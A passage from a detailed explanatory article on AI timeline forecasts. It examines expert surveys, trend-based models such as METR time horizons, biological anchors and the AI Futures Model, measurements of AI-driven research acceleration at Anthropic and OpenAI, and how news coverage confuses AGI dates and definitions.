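| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50%. That requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, the median falls in 2057, about seven years later than the headline date. This gap grows quickly as the chance of AGI this century shrinks. If the experts had given it a 50% chance, the overall median would be 2100, and with any lower chance there would be no median this century.

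This calculation treats the panel as if it were a single person, which is only roughly right. Suppose that the panel has three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 20%. If Ben and Carla swapped their answers in the middle column, the median would be 40%, the same as the product. Multiplying medians works well when the people most confident that AGI will come at all also expect it soonest. That is plausible for a real panel, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

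The event being forecast is also slightly uncertain. The institute's main definition sets the threshold at a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the same post describes a commercial AI system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could outperform 90% of accountants years before it outperformed the best one, so panelists with the footnote's definition in mind should have given later dates.

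The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Electricity is a level 8, a "technology of the century". Agriculture is a level 9, and the rise of humans is a level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10, a combined 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI.

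The same panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 was about 20%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, and a few very confident people can raise an average. But the experts may well believe both, because AI could transform society before it beats good professionals in every office job. Using an AGI date as a stand-in for the date of transformation would miss that possibility.

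Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual ratings moved in both directions. Of the participants the institute compared, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

### A share of the panel reported as a chance

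In early results from LEAP, announced in 2025, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But panelists had forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario. After critics raised the issue, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability that progress will be rapid. One panelist might think there is a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to exaggerate it. Both should answer 23% when asked what share will choose "rapid", although the first gives rapid progress a 23% chance and the second gives it none.

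The first panelist's best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, here 23%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 0%, because the most likely share is zero. Few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering as if the question were about a probability.

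An unreliable panel also distorts answers. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect 80% of panelists to recognize it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Their best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 34%.

The institute had a good reason to ask panelists to forecast a vote. People will probably disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote at least gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. But this scoring rewards panelists for predicting their colleagues' votes, while readers want to know what the experts think will happen. Asking panelists separately for their own probability and for the vote they expect would serve both purposes, though it would make the survey longer.

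Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that calling this slow could lead panelists to treat it as the minimum amount of progress. A coauthor replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Panelists had to choose the best match of the three scenarios, so the share for "slow" also covers futures with much less progress than that scenario describes.

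The 2026 AGI question avoids confusing a share with a probability because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Panelists are still forecasting a vote, so one who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2050.

### Who gets asked

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

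A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. To limit bias, AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50 each, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI, or annoyed by such worries, would be less drawn to reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

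The paper also covers non-response. Women made up about 10% of the people invited but responded at about 66% of the overall rate, so they were about 6.6% of respondents. If women's average probability for some event differed from men's by 20 percentage points, a large gap, correcting the shortfall would move the overall average by about 0.7 points. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

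These checks cover demographic groups, but opinions can differ within each group. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early.

The 2024 survey has a gap that biases its results in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have recently published less at the venues the survey recruits from. These employees see new models first, and the Anthropic staff whom Sacher and colleagues surveyed expected far more from AI by 2030 than the public did. They also have money and reputations invested in fast progress, so including more of them would add both information and bias.

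LEAP's experts include 20 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. In its first three surveys, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), where chance alone would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are skeptical and industry staff enthusiastic. The evidence is weaker for staff at the leading companies, who made up only about a quarter of the industry group.

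Those companies' chief executives expect much faster progress than the panel does. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

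Another survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The organizers borrowed AI Impacts' instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The median answer was 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, so every respondent gave AGI at least even odds by 2045. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, a quarter of researchers thought there was less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048.

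The FAOL date of 2098 is 65 years later than the safety leaders' median, but the two surveys differ in more than their respondents. FAOL covers every occupation, not just 90% of them, and the last tenth may be the hardest to automate. The researchers also answered 14 months before the safety leaders. LEAP is a fairer comparison because its AGI question came only about two months after the summit survey. Its overall median of about 2057 is 24 years later than the safety leaders', even though the safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs and LEAP's doesn't. Several safety leaders said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

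People who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so they are unlikely to be at such a meeting. One attendee complained that the organizers had selected people partly for sharing a set of views and had then reported agreement among them. The results include only people who allowed their answers to be published, which narrows the group further. The survey is useful for learning what this community believes, and the community could be right, but 59 similar answers from people who read and talk to one another are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones.

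The group's views also change quickly. By November 2026 several of its best-known members expected extreme developments within a year or so, according to Mother Jones, and Kokotajlo said he now thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come in 2027. Most people in the field still thought the worst risks were more likely to be a few years away. A survey from February may already be out of date for this community, and AI Impacts' answers from December 2024 are even older.

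Researchers' opinions can look quite different in a small poll with a looser definition of AGI. Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers online in early October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the biggest risk of AI") reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within about five years. In the same poll, 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but anyone who said both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough must have used more than one definition.

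## Models that calculate a date for transformative AI

Some forecasters build models that calculate a date for transformative AI from stated assumptions. Readers can change an assumption they doubt and see how far the date moves, which they cannot do when a survey respondent names a year without explaining it. Many of these models extend a trend, but the forecaster must make several further assumptions to get a date from it.

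### From a trend to a date

METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes four times out of five, was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If AI becomes transformative when this horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which is about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and gives a date of June 2029.

METR's data supply only the starting point and the recent doubling time. The date also depends on three claims:

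- AI counts as transformative at a horizon of 2,000 hours.
- The horizon on METR's tests tracks what AI can do outside them.
- The horizon will keep doubling every four months until 2029.

Changing these claims moves the date by very different amounts:

| Change to the example | Date |
|---|---|
| No change | June 2029 |
| The threshold is one work-month (167 hours) | April 2028 |
| The threshold is ten work-years | July 2030 |
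| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | June 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before | February 2031 |
| The horizon on real work was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every eight months | May 2035 |

Raising the threshold from a work-month to ten work-years makes it 120 times as long, but delays the forecast date by only a little over two years because growth is exponential. It is less clear whether any length of task is the right threshold. The AI Futures Project, which built the best-known model of this kind, acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. A system might be able to finish any clearly specified year-long project and still be bad at deciding which projects are worth doing.

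The last row tests the claim that METR's horizon tracks real work. It starts from Naam's estimate for tasks inside OpenAI and assumes an eight-month doubling time to illustrate his argument that the gap between tests and real work is widening. If the horizon for real work starts at 16 minutes but grows as fast as the horizon on tests, the date is early 2031. A constant gap therefore delays the date by 20 months, and a widening one delays it by six years.

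The remaining rows change the path. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months

With d = 4, q = 0.9 and n = 9.3, this comes to 25 months instead of 37. Past data can't determine q, so forecasters choose it mostly by thinking about what drives progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. It extrapolates the computing power available for training AI and uses the human brain as a guide to how much is enough. Epoch AI describes the method in a review of timeline models. It has four steps:

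1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI system, using several comparisons with biology, or anchors. One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime. Another is all the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain. Others assume an AI system with as many adjustable parameters as the brain or the genome has, and estimate what training it would take.
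2. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability distribution over the amount of computation required.
3. Forecast the largest training run that a developer could afford in each year, from the falling price of hardware, improvements in training methods and growing willingness to spend.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then.

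Suppose a developer could afford a run of 10^24 calculations in 2020, and each of the three factors in step 3 doubles every two and a half years. Together, they increase the effective size of the largest run tenfold every 2.8 years. The developer could then meet a requirement of 10^33 calculations in 2045.

The anchors range from about 10^24 calculations, the low estimate for a human lifetime, to 10^52, the high estimate for evolution. In the example, developers could afford the lowest immediately and would reach the highest in 2098. But a training run in 2098 would cost two billion times as much as one in 2020, far more than the world economy produces, so the real date would be later. Because the range is so wide, the answer depends largely on the weights in step 2.

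Cotra's weights gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In 2022 Cotra changed the model's inputs, which moved the median to 2040. Epoch AI attributes the change partly to a lower bar for what counts as transformative and partly to more confidence that scaling up existing methods would be enough.

It is too early to check either median, but the bottom of the range has already proved too low, since developers have trained many models with more than 10^24 calculations without transforming society. The forecasting model also leaves out the help AI could give in developing more advanced AI, which now worries Cotra most. In November 2026 Mother Jones quoted Cotra, by then at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

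Later models based on computing power have moved the same way. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026 these models' central estimates were in the 2030s, but that nobody had independently validated the influential models. They recommend the kind of adversarial testing that climate and economic models receive.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI using a method that deliberately ignores almost everything people know about how AI works. The method treats each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced transformative AI and so far hasn't, and estimates the chance of success in the coming years from the number of failures.

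The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its track record. After n failures and no successes, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. Before any trials, that is one half, which is absurd for the first year of a difficult research program. Davidson therefore replaced the one half with a much smaller first-trial probability, p. The chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is then

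m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

AI research is usually dated from 1956, so by 2020 it had failed 64 times. The chance of success by 2036, another 16 trials, depends heavily on p:

| First-trial probability | Trials begin in 1956 | Trials begin in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 64% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 5% |

Counting trials from 2012, when modern neural networks took off, instead of 1956 changes the forecast a great deal under Laplace's rule. It changes the forecast very little when p is small, because a few dozen failures would not surprise someone who expected success to take centuries. With p at 1 in 300 and trials counted from 1956, the chance by 2100 is 18%, and the median date is 2383.

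The forecast also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed amount of research effort, and researchers put as much effort into 2020–2036 as into the previous 64 years, those 16 years count as 64 trials and the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%. Davidson's method, which averages over choices like these, gave 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, according to Epoch AI.

This method's main weakness is that it doesn't account for recent progress in AI. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Davidson's calculation counts 2026 as one more year without transformative AI, which makes the forecast slightly later. The result is more useful as a starting point to combine with other evidence than as a forecast on its own. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, moved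 away from such methods in a revised forecast and toward models of how AI develops, which shortened its timelines. Its median in Epoch AI's review is 2043.

Epoch AI's staff combined the models by weighting each one by how much they trusted it. One member gave 42% of the weight to biological anchors and 50% to semi-informative priors, while another gave them 83% and 8%. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is about 26% with the first set of weights and about 41% with the second. The staff's combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for forecasts based on people's judgment.

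### The AI Futures Model

The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the automated coder, which is narrower than transformative AI. An automated coder is an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project then forecasts how fast AI would improve once it can do much of the work of developing its successors.

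The original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute many times, varying the assumptions about how fast it grows and how much AI helps. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given year is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

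In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project had switched to METR's expanded test and added three new models. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the required 80% horizon, from three years of work to one.

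The simple calculation from 3.1 hours shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 work-years | 60 | May 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 work-years | 44 | January 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 work-year | 37 | June 2029 |

The shorter doubling time accounts for most of the change. The lower threshold is more questionable, because Kokotajlo lowered it after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, whose results had already helped shorten the doubling time. One release therefore made the forecast earlier in two ways. This isn't necessarily double counting, since a model can be more useful than its measured horizon suggests, but the lower threshold rests on personal impressions.

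Kokotajlo's mid-2028 is about a year earlier than the simple calculation's June 2029, although the best horizon known in April was only about half as long as the one used in that calculation. The AI Futures Model gives an earlier date because it allows each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the last, and because it has AI speed up the research that produces effective compute. These effects don't have to be large to explain the gap, since shortening each doubling by 10% in the simple calculation gives June 2028. The project also expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which makes its date later than it would otherwise be.

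*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the project published in August, lists "huge weaknesses" in this method, including the unknown threshold and strong disagreement about how much the trend should steepen, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The project therefore added two other ways to estimate the compute that an automated coder requires. One uses revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

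The project explains the uplift method with a simpler calculation. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

where u is the uplift now and U is the uplift that an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, so the wait from August 2026 is 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months.

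| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| U is 32, the median in the full model | September 2028 |
| u is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| u is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| d is 3.5 months | November 2027 |

This threshold is easier to estimate than a time horizon, but the present level of uplift is now hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2, and using 4 instead of 1.2 moves the calculated date by 20 months. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, while METR thinks its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in its study.

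All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But they differ only in how they estimate the compute that an automated coder requires. The simulation of how fast effective compute grows is the same, and any mistake in it affects all three. The authors then combined the methods with their own judgment, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development:

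| Chance of an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

The authors use the same model and data, but their medians are more than two years apart. Their 90% dates differ by four decades because Lifland and Halstead assign a much higher probability to the trend stalling.

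### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Dates earlier than the simple trend gives depend largely on the premise that AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that premise. METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29 with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

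The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

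This figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate their improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

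Much also depends on the last few points on the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. A jump from building a larger model wouldn't imply that progress will be as fast over the next year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, based partly on what staff reported, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup by October. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR (2026)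 had criticized Anthropic's earlier surveys in May, recommending a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

A twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress aren't necessarily inconsistent. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's work. A common simplification is

progress = L^a × C^(1 − a)

where L is research labor, C is computing power for experiments and a is the importance of labor. If a is 0.3 and C stays the same, making labor 12 times as productive makes progress 2.1 times as fast. The match is no confirmation, since an exponent of 0.5 would give 3.5. But it shows why speeding up staff is much easier than speeding up progress. With a at 0.3, doubling the pace of progress takes a tenfold gain in labor.

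Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report, which runs to about 100 pages. METR kept the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

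METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access, and one coauthor received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, Mother Jones reports. Any lack of independence seems a smaller problem here than the missing evidence. METR judged that Anthropic's public report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

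### OpenAI's smaller figure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, covers the agents and money researchers use, the work they do with them, and the results, including scores on OpenAI's own version of ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that OpenAI's index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. The difference is only 17%, and OpenAI noted that its models score higher on its version of the index than on the original.

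The two companies' results are hard to compare because the baselines differ. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's comparison is with the best models from any company. The 14-point trend also covers the period since August 2025, so any recent acceleration has already raised the baseline and makes the increase look smaller. Epoch AI found that growth in the field's best score had already become 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, and put the rate for other models at 6 points a year. Against that rate, OpenAI's 16.4 would be a large acceleration, but one that began before AI was doing much research.

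By October, agents were completing 46% of OpenAI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

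OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. They still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the latest models, although pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, agents working alone were failing at about two-thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. These results are compatible because the intern works under human direction, but how agents perform without that direction matters for a forecast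 of full automation. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures of researchers' activity.

In late November OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. OpenAI's ECI figures, by contrast, show steady growth that sped up slightly.

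Anthropic's development has probably sped up, and AI probably caused a good part of the speedup, but a company-wide doubling caused by AI is one reading of noisy data. OpenAI's figures are easier to check and suggest a much smaller change. Neither study measures progress on work that is hard to score.

Even if AI really doubles the speed of research, progress may not keep accelerating, because research may also get harder. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If the next equal gain takes twice as much research, it takes as long as the last one did. If it takes only one and a half times as much, successive gains take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on, and an infinite series of them would take four years in total. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several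 times during the project. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

### The November update

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. An AI company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

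Their main new input was an estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This follows roughly from METR's two figures, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
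| Trend in Anthropic's share of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the first row. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Keeping only the matching simulations assumes that METR's estimate is right and that reality followed one of the model's unlikely paths. But the estimate may have been too high, or the model may have been wrong, which they investigate without reaching a firm conclusion.

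A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that METR would report a speedup this large 60% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who trusted the model's 4% should then raise the probability of a real speedup to

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

That is a large update, but it still leaves the speedup far from established. Someone who never trusted the model would start from a higher figure and end up closer to the authors' view. Starting from OpenAI's 17% instead would put AI's contribution far below 1.7x, even if AI received all the credit.

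Zvi Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but was less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz would still be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

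## Why the three kinds of forecast are confused

Forecasts of spending, test results and transformative AI often appear in the same document. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers the big cloud companies' capital expenditure, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and AI's test scores. Benaich's predictions for the next twelve months include an AI agent that halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, and "AGI 2027". His only stated reason for the AGI prediction is that AI is advancing very fast. Lee comments that there is plenty of evidence of fast progress but none connecting it to AGI.

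### One word for several events

Anyone who repeats "AGI 2027" has to supply its meaning. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* ("In 2027 AI changes from 'humanity's assistant' to 'an entity that makes its own decisions'") told Hong Kong readers that Benaich's report predicts, in an extremely confident tone, that AI exceeding people's broad intelligence will arrive in 2027. Benaich gave neither a definition nor a probability, so the etnet writer added both the definition and the confidence.

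Lee considers a defense of leaving AGI undefined. Experts don't agree on what AGI is, and the definition largely determines the answer, so leaving it open could be the honest choice. But then nobody will be able to show that the prediction was wrong.

Company leaders' dates are hard to compare for a similar reason, and they also change quickly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In ten months the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, so reporters who quote him accurately can give different dates.

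Hassabis seems to have a demanding target in mind. In April he listed several things that AI systems still lacked, including the ability to keep learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has forecast "minimal AGI" before 2028. If a reporter drops the word "minimal", the two men's dates look comparable.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement, however. On Metaculus, switching from the easier criteria for AGI to the harder ones moves the median date by about three years, while Benaich's 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are 23 years apart. Sometimes a stricter definition even comes with an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's AGI has to beat top experts and LEAP's only a 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues gave the project's version a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.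 They and the LEAP panel would disagree about how fast AI will improve even if they shared a definition.

A shared definition makes it easier to see how large a disagreement is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in November. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The 13 years between these dates are a poor measure of their disagreement, because the milestones differ and a median doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. Patel also reports the probability each gave to the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

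### How AGI moved to 2034

On October 12, 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Further down, Voss gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, with autonomous coding systems arriving in the early 2030s. Neither version matches Kokotajlo's own forecasts:

| Forecast of AGI | Date |
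|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's likeliest year, April 2025 | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2025 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median, January 2026 | December 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | about mid-2029 |
| Eli Lifland's median, January 2026 | January 2035 |

The 2034 date goes back to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released at the end of that year. The model has separate dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the first news stories appeared, the project's website showed dates based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and several newspapers took them for Kokotajlo's. The coding date in Voss's article supports this explanation, since Lifland's median for automated coding was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. So 2034 was probably the model's date for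 superintelligence on Lifland's assumptions.

Earlier reports correctly attached the date to superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that superintelligence could arrive closer to 2034. The trade publication Capacity also gave 2034 for superintelligence, but presented the story as a delay to AGI. Voss's explanation for the delay shares phrases with Capacity's, and by October the date for superintelligence had appeared in a headline about AGI.

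Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, not the seven that the headline implies. He reversed more than half of that shift in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and moved his dates slightly earlier again in August. A reader of Voss's article in October would have concluded that one of the best-known forecasters was moving his dates later, in a year when he had been moving them earlier.

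Much of the other evidence in the article was also old. Voss cites a 2024 remark by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. Voss gives the dates, so a careful reader can take the age of the evidence into account.

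Voss also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method and gave no date, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 through a technique nobody had yet tried.

Even careful forecasters mix milestones when they look back. The AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018, with the statements behind them:

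| When | Median for AGI in the history | What Kokotajlo had forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | A 30% chance of machines matching people by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | A 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing "the point of no return" by 2030 |
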